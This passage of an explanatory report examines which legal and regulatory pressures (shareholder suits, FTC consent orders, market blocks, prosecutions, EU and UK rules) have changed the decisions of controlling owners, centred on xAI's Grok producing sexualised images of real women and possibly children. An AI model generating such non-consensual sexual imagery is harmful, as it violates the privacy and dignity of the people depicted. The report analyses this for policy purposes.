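The standard of proof is the greatest obstacle for shareholders. Texas law presumes that SpaceX's directors acted in good faith and were properly informed. Shareholders must disprove at least part of this and also show fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. Blue Bell's shareholders accused its directors of never setting up a system to keep themselves informed about food safety, which on its face is none of these. The same complaint against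 SpaceX's board over Grok would therefore probably fail, unless shareholders could show something worse, such as that directors knew Grok was making illegal images of children and let it continue.

A company may even be able to escape existing lawsuits by moving to another state. In April 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed three suits that shareholders had filed against Tesla's leaders before the carmaker moved to Texas (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*). The shareholders appealed the following month (Price, 2026, *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*).

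Even a successful derivative suit would pay nothing to the people Grok undressed in pictures, because damages go to the company. Musk holds about 46% of SpaceX's shares, counting those he has yet to earn, so if he paid SpaceX $100 million, about $46 million of it would in effect still belong to him. Unlike investors, who can decline to buy the shares if they dislike these terms, the women in the pictures had no choice about dealing with xAI.

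## Which outside pressures have changed an owner's decisions?

A controlling owner can replace directors and dismiss staff, but can't remove a regulator, a judge or a foreign government. The women whose photos Grok altered depend mostly on these outsiders for protection.

The longest record of outside pressure comes from privacy law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has put Facebook and Twitter under consent orders, which are binding settlements that impose continuing duties on a company.

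### What Facebook's order took from Zuckerberg

Facebook, now Meta, accepted its first FTC order in 2012, promising not to mislead users about privacy. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had broken that promise by sharing data about users' friends with outside apps, even when those friends had chosen strict settings. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and to follow a stricter order for 20 years.

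According to the FTC (2019), its new order ended Mark Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. The order required Facebook's board to create a privacy committee of independent directors, chosen by an independent nominating committee. Only a supermajority of the board can remove privacy committee members.

The order also requires compliance officers to run the privacy programme. The privacy committee approves their appointment, and only the committee can dismiss them. Most companies' safety staff lack this protection.

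Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the company is following the privacy programme, and every year that it is complying with the whole order. Anyone who signs a false certification risks civil and criminal penalties, so a chief executive has a personal reason to check whether it is true.

An outside assessor examines Facebook's privacy programme every two years and reports to the committee every quarter. The assessor must gather and test evidence independently rather than rely mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can remove an assessor it doesn't trust. Facebook must also review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and record its decisions.

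A similar order on misuse would have constrained the photo-editing company's founder. If the compliance officer wrote on Wednesday that nobody had tested the filter, the founder could still launch on Thursday, but could not fire the officer or keep the record from the assessor. A few weeks later, the founder would have to sign a statement that the company had followed its safety programme.

The FTC's commissioners voted three to two to approve the settlement. Rohit Chopra, who voted against it, argued that it left the company's financial incentives intact.

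### The dispute over whether Meta broke the order

In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaching the order and proposed tougher terms. These would have barred Meta from using minors' data for targeted advertising. They would also have barred it from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. MediaPost's *Judge Sides With FTC In Fight With Meta Over Teens' Data* reports that Meta called the allegations "without merit" and said it would have spent $5 billion on the programme by the end of that year.

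Since then, Meta and the FTC have mostly argued about whether the agency may reopen the order. Meta says only a court can change the terms. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, noted that Meta had waived its right to challenge the order when it settled. But the same court revived Meta's case in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025).

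MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the government asked a judge to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the proceedings. Almost three years after the FTC made its accusation, the two sides were still arguing about who had the power to act on it.

The order is also limited to what the company does with people's data, so a chatbot that flirts with children can still pass a privacy review. The order was already in force in early 2024, when Zuckerberg allegedly rejected a control that would have let parents switch off Meta's chatbots.

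### When Twitter's staff refused Musk

Twitter accepted its order in 2022, a few months before Elon Musk bought the company. The order required Twitter to maintain a thorough data security programme and limit employees' access to users' private information, according to The Washington Times (2024).

That December, Musk invited outside writers to search the company's records for evidence of political bias. He reportedly told staff to give one writer "full access to everything at Twitter", according to a February 2024 letter from then FTC chair Lina Khan to House Republicans (MediaPost's *Twitter Staff Defied Musk To Protect Users' Privacy, FTC Says*). Such access could have exposed private messages and phone numbers.

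Two senior security employees, Andrew Sayler and Seth Wilson, told investigators that they had declined to give the writer Bari Weiss direct access to the systems, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Weiss and the other writers instead worked with employees who used the systems for them. Khan credits long-serving security staff with adding safeguards in her letter. The Sun Journal reports that Musk's directions had conflicted with the order.

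This is a rare documented case in which employees limited what a controlling owner had told them to do. A federal order can make such a refusal easier, because an engineer can warn the owner about a legal risk instead of only offering an opinion that the idea is bad.

It is harder to know how much the order influenced Sayler and Wilson. Sayler told investigators that Musk's instruction showed disregard for the "sensitivity and security" of the company's systems. A careful security engineer could have said the same if the order had not existed. But the order gave the FTC grounds to question staff under oath, which is partly why the episode became public.

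Khan was also defending her own investigation. The House Judiciary Committee (2023) had demanded that she justify asking Twitter to identify every journalist who had received access to its internal communications. A regulator that can question a company at any time could use that power to harass the owner's friends, so the committee's concern was reasonable even if the security staff were right.

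Sayler and Wilson had both left the company by the time of Khan's letter. An order that protects users' data doesn't necessarily protect the employees who enforce it, which is a reason to prefer Facebook's rule that only the privacy committee can dismiss compliance officers.

### Matching pressure to changes in Grok

No consent order covered Grok's image editor, so governments had to pressure xAI after the abuse had begun. If a kind of pressure worked, the company should have changed something afterward.

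| Date in 2026 | Pressure | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asks X for an explanation | Limits image editing to paying users about four days later |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | Announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing on 14 January |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | The same announcement, two days later |
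| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation | The same announcement, that day |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a case | No prompt change known |
| 3 February | French police search X's Paris office | No prompt change known |
| 20 April | Paris prosecutors summon Musk for questioning | Musk does not appear |
| By 14 October | Ofcom tells X about a flaw in its age checks | Fixes the flaw immediately |
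| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue | Condemns the content and promises to pursue "bad actors" |

The January dates are consistent with pressure having worked, but they don't show which pressure mattered. So many governments acted within ten days that almost any change in mid-January would have closely followed several of their actions. Bad publicity was also growing, and xAI's engineers may have needed about two weeks to build the restrictions anyway.

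The restrictions worked better on X than in Grok's separate app and website, and the limits of UK law may help explain why. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search. The Act generally does not cover images made privately with a chatbot unless they are pornographic or other users can see them. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service.

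The company's fix was strongest on X, where the regulator had the most power. But journalists and victims could also see the pictures there, and embarrassment alone could have led Musk to deal with X first.

### Losing a market

Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access to Grok after the company promised safeguards. SpaceX's prospectus warned investors of possible "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Companies list many risks that never happen, so the warning shows only that SpaceX's lawyers thought the possibility worth disclosing.

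Brazil provides a clearer test of outside pressure. In August 2024 a judge on its supreme court ordered X to block certain accounts and appoint a legal representative in the country. When X refused, the court blocked the whole site. It also froze the local assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, as Moneywise's *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors* mentions. X gave in, and Brazilians regained access in October, less than six weeks after losing it.

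The Brazilian case is more convincing than the January dates because Musk had publicly refused a specific demand before his company met it. But the case also shows that blocks are dangerous, because a government can use them to silence critics as well as to protect women from abusive images. Musk and others saw the judge's demand as censorship, and millions of people who had done nothing wrong lost access to the site for weeks.

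App stores could have applied similar pressure without a court. US lawmakers asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok. Musk had been boasting about Grok's place in Apple's ranking, so removal would have taken away something he valued. But people were still downloading Grok on 19 January, and neither store is known to have removed it. Apple and Google also have their own commercial interests, and victims cannot vote them out or appeal to them.

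### The slower investigations

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed and limited the risks of adding Grok, and whether X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment before the launch (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The second issue matters more for prevention because it concerns what X's managers did before anyone complained.

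Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or closely related to it.

The case was still undecided on 3 December, more than ten months after it opened, which is not unusually slow. That day, the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, in proceedings that began in April 2024 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Meta can still reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

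X has also shown that a company can comply with a regulator while fighting it in court. In late 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks could mislead users. The following July, the Commission approved X's plan to correct the violations (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026), but X was still asking a court to cancel the fine. That September, the US Justice Department backed X's challenge (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026), and such support from a powerful government can let an owner resist for longer.

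Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some X accounts in Britain could view pornography without proof that the user was an adult. X changed its system immediately after Ofcom raised this. Ofcom then narrowed its inquiry to illegal content, but it made no finding on whether X had met its duties to children and said it could return to that question.

Ofcom used its legal powers to collect evidence and found a particular flaw, which X then corrected. This is better evidence than the January restrictions that a regulator can change what X does. But the flaw appeared only under certain conditions and wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok, and fixing it probably took little effort. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) adds that Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok in the same update.

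By then the investigation was nine months old, and Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law over the sexualised images. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, though it says the legal bar is high. Ofcom has to let X respond to the evidence before it decides, which protects X from unfair punishment but does nothing for the victims in the meantime.

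### What victims and states can win in court

After Jess Asato, a British MP, criticised Musk and Grok, users prompted the chatbot to make sexualised images of her. In June 2026, without waiting for Ofcom, she sued xAI for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. She later asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026).

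If Asato wins, the scope of the order will matter more than the damages. xAI might be able to obey a narrow order by teaching Grok to recognise her face, which would not protect other women. But her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. A judgment on that basis would help other victims bring claims.

In November, Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok (Stanciuc, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, 2026). The states argue that Musk's companies disregarded safety when they built and released the chatbot (OPB, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*, 2026). The company's response, much like Musk's in January, emphasized misconduct by users (Focal News, *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery*, 2026). xAI had already sued one such user in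 July (24matins, *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI*, 2026), which may deter others but doesn't repair a filter.

Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $25 million, a very small sum for SpaceX, if the court counted 10,000 images separately, and $2.5 billion if it counted a million.

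SpaceX estimated its potential liability from several pending matters at roughly $530 million. According to Moneywise, these include investigations into Grok's sexualised images. The sum equals about ten days of SpaceX's 2025 revenue and 0.03% of the $1.75 trillion valuation it sought when it listed.

In August 2026, a victim of child abuse accused xAI of training Grok on images of the abuse, according to Jonniaux (2026) in *Pédocriminalité : cette plainte pourrait forcer Elon Musk à détruire Grok*. The headline suggests that the case could force Musk to destroy the model. That outcome is speculative, and the victim would first have to prove what was in the training data. But being forced to change or destroy a model could cost an owner far more than damages, so the threat would give the owner more reason than a fine to check the data in advance.

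### When the owner could go to prison

A company pays its fines, but a criminal investigation can target its owner personally. In August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, who owns the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris. Prosecutors suspected him of complicity in crimes on Telegram, including the spread of child abuse images, and said the company had not cooperated with the authorities. A judge released him on bail of €5 million but barred him from leaving France.

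Within a month, Telegram removed a feature that helped strangers nearby find each other, which scammers had abused. In September, Durov announced that Telegram would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, if it received a valid legal request. Its previous policy had mentioned only terrorism suspects. In December, after long declining to do so, Telegram joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that helps companies block known child abuse images.

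The new policy appears to have had an effect. Telegram reported meeting 14 US requests for user data in the first nine months of 2024, and 900 for the full year. Some of the increase may have come from police who started asking because they now expected an answer. Durov maintained that little had changed in principle, since Telegram could already disclose such data in many countries. Even so, the arrest very likely influenced the timing of the policy change.

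Durov controlled Telegram so completely that pressuring him was enough to pressure the company. An owner's power is useful to a prosecutor in such cases because nobody else has to agree to the change. But arresting owners is also troubling, because a government could jail one for refusing to hand over dissidents' messages. Users who relied on Telegram for protection from their own governments had reason to worry.

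The Paris prosecutor's office has had less success with Musk. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) describes an investigation that covered sexualised images, Holocaust denial and X's promotion of extremist content. Musk ignored a summons to appear in April. In May, investigating judges took over, and the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. This would make them official suspects, a step well short of conviction. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect if the suspects did not appear.

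*Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for that step in late August. Durov was in France when the police wanted him, and Musk was not. Personal liability is therefore a strong pressure only when a government can reach the person.

Britain's Online Safety Act makes senior managers personally liable in limited circumstances. Ofcom can require a company to name a manager responsible for answering a demand for information. If the company fails to answer and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this, the manager commits a crime and can go to prison for up to two years. Managers can also face prosecution if their consent or neglect leads the company to defy certain Ofcom decisions on protecting children.

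These duties make it riskier for a manager to obstruct an investigation, but a manager does not commit a crime just by launching an untested filter. The named manager may not be the owner, so a head of compliance could face prosecution because an owner in another country refused to release the documents.

### Rules for what happens before an incident

Most of these pressures start after someone has been harmed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is meant to influence companies before that happens. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

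Under the code's safety chapter, developers that sign agree to decide who oversees severe risks, who manages them and who checks the work, and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power. They also agree to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of one include leaders who set a clear tone, pay that does not encourage excessive risk, and staff who feel able to challenge decisions, as shown by anonymous surveys.

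This is close to the approach that research on hospitals and refineries would support, but the safety chapter is mainly about catastrophes. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. Undressing people in photos isn't one of them, although developers must also look for other severe risks. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign the code at all. The grading of xAI's safety framework showed that a company can score well on tone without promising much protection.

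California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to give staff an anonymous reporting channel, publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new frontier models. They may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so a leader who approves a false claim about those risks exposes the company to a fine. The law doesn't apply to the photo editor's filter, because it covers only catastrophic risks.

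The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers the misuse that SB 53 leaves out, and it applies whether or not a chief executive cares about the victims. The ban is easier to apply to an app that advertises undressing than to a general image editor that undresses people only when a user finds the right words. For general editors, much will depend on what safeguards regulators expect. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new rule when it has yet to finish enforcing the Digital Services Act against Grok.

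Britain is also moving towards prevention. In September 2026, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026). It is too early to tell whether the British measures or the EU ban has reduced abuse.

### Which pressures are strongest?

The table ranks the pressures from least to most dependent on the owner's goodwill. The ranking is a judgement based on a few cases, and some of the pressures have hardly been used against an AI company.

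| Pressure | Speed | Durability | Reliance on the owner's goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a national market | Days to weeks | Uncertain once access returns | Low, if the market matters to the owner |
| Arrest or prosecution of the owner | Weeks at Telegram; no visible effect on Musk after months | Telegram kept cooperating after the arrest | Low, if the government can reach the owner |
| Consent order | Years to obtain, but staff can cite it at once | Up to 20 years | Fairly low, if someone protected from dismissal enforces it |
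| Regulator's investigation | Months to find a fault; immediate repair of one flaw at X | Depends on continued checks | Moderate |
| Lawsuits and fines | Usually years | A payment changes little unless a court also orders a repair | Moderate, because a rich owner can pay and carry on |
| Duty to publish a safety framework | Applies before an incident | As long as the law lasts | High, because the company writes its own promises |
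| Voluntary code | Applies before an incident | Until the company withdraws | Very high |

Removal from app stores would probably be among the fastest forms of pressure, but there is no case of its use against Grok to judge it by. It would also mean relying on Apple's and Google's goodwill instead of Musk's.

A market block suits an emergency because it can stop widespread abuse while a company repairs its tool. It is poorly suited to overseeing safeguards day to day because it also stops lawful uses, and governments won't keep imposing it over every gap in a filter. A consent order can cover day-to-day decisions about safeguards, but a regulator usually obtains one only after a company has broken the law. Facebook's second order came seven years after its first, which it had allegedly violated.

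### Does pressure produce only minimal compliance?

Companies under pressure may do just enough to satisfy a regulator. xAI's restrictions of January 2026 support this objection, since some applied only where the images were illegal. X's record on other content also supports it. In May 2026 X agreed with Ofcom (2026) to meet targets for reviewing reports of illegal hate and terrorist material and to submit performance figures every quarter. It met the speed targets, but Ofcom remained concerned about how it handled the material.

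A company can meet a speed target without making good decisions. Suppose reviewers at a social network receive 1,000 reports and have 48 hours to assess each one. If they spend one minute on reports that need ten, they will easily meet the deadline but miss illegal posts. Staff at Stafford Hospital faced the same temptation with waiting times and went further by falsifying records.

Minimal compliance can still help people. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined the operator of a pornography site £700,000 for not having age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. The site introduced the checks. A child who can no longer open the site is just as well protected even if the operator acted only to avoid further trouble. Likewise, when an image tool blocks changes to a woman's picture, she is protected whether or not the owner sincerely regrets what happened to others.

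The effect of minimal compliance depends on what the regulator tests. Suppose one regulator publishes a list of 1,000 abusive requests and requires a filter to block 95% of them. The easiest way to pass is to block the listed requests and ignore all others. A second regulator sets the same standard but has testers write new requests every month and keep them secret. Even a company that cares only about passing has to build a filter that works on wording it has never seen.

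Ofcom planned to use its own accounts and devices to examine X and the Grok account in February and March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Regular tests of this kind would reveal if a company had weakened a safeguard after press coverage declined, as long as the company could not recognise the testers' accounts.

The objection is strongest for products that regulators have not yet thought about. British law was not written for a chatbot that people could use to make illegal images in private, so Ofcom had no rule to enforce when users did this in Grok's own app. A careful owner would have tested the app anyway. Until the law covers a new product, its safeguards depend on people inside the company and on whether the owner lets them do their work.
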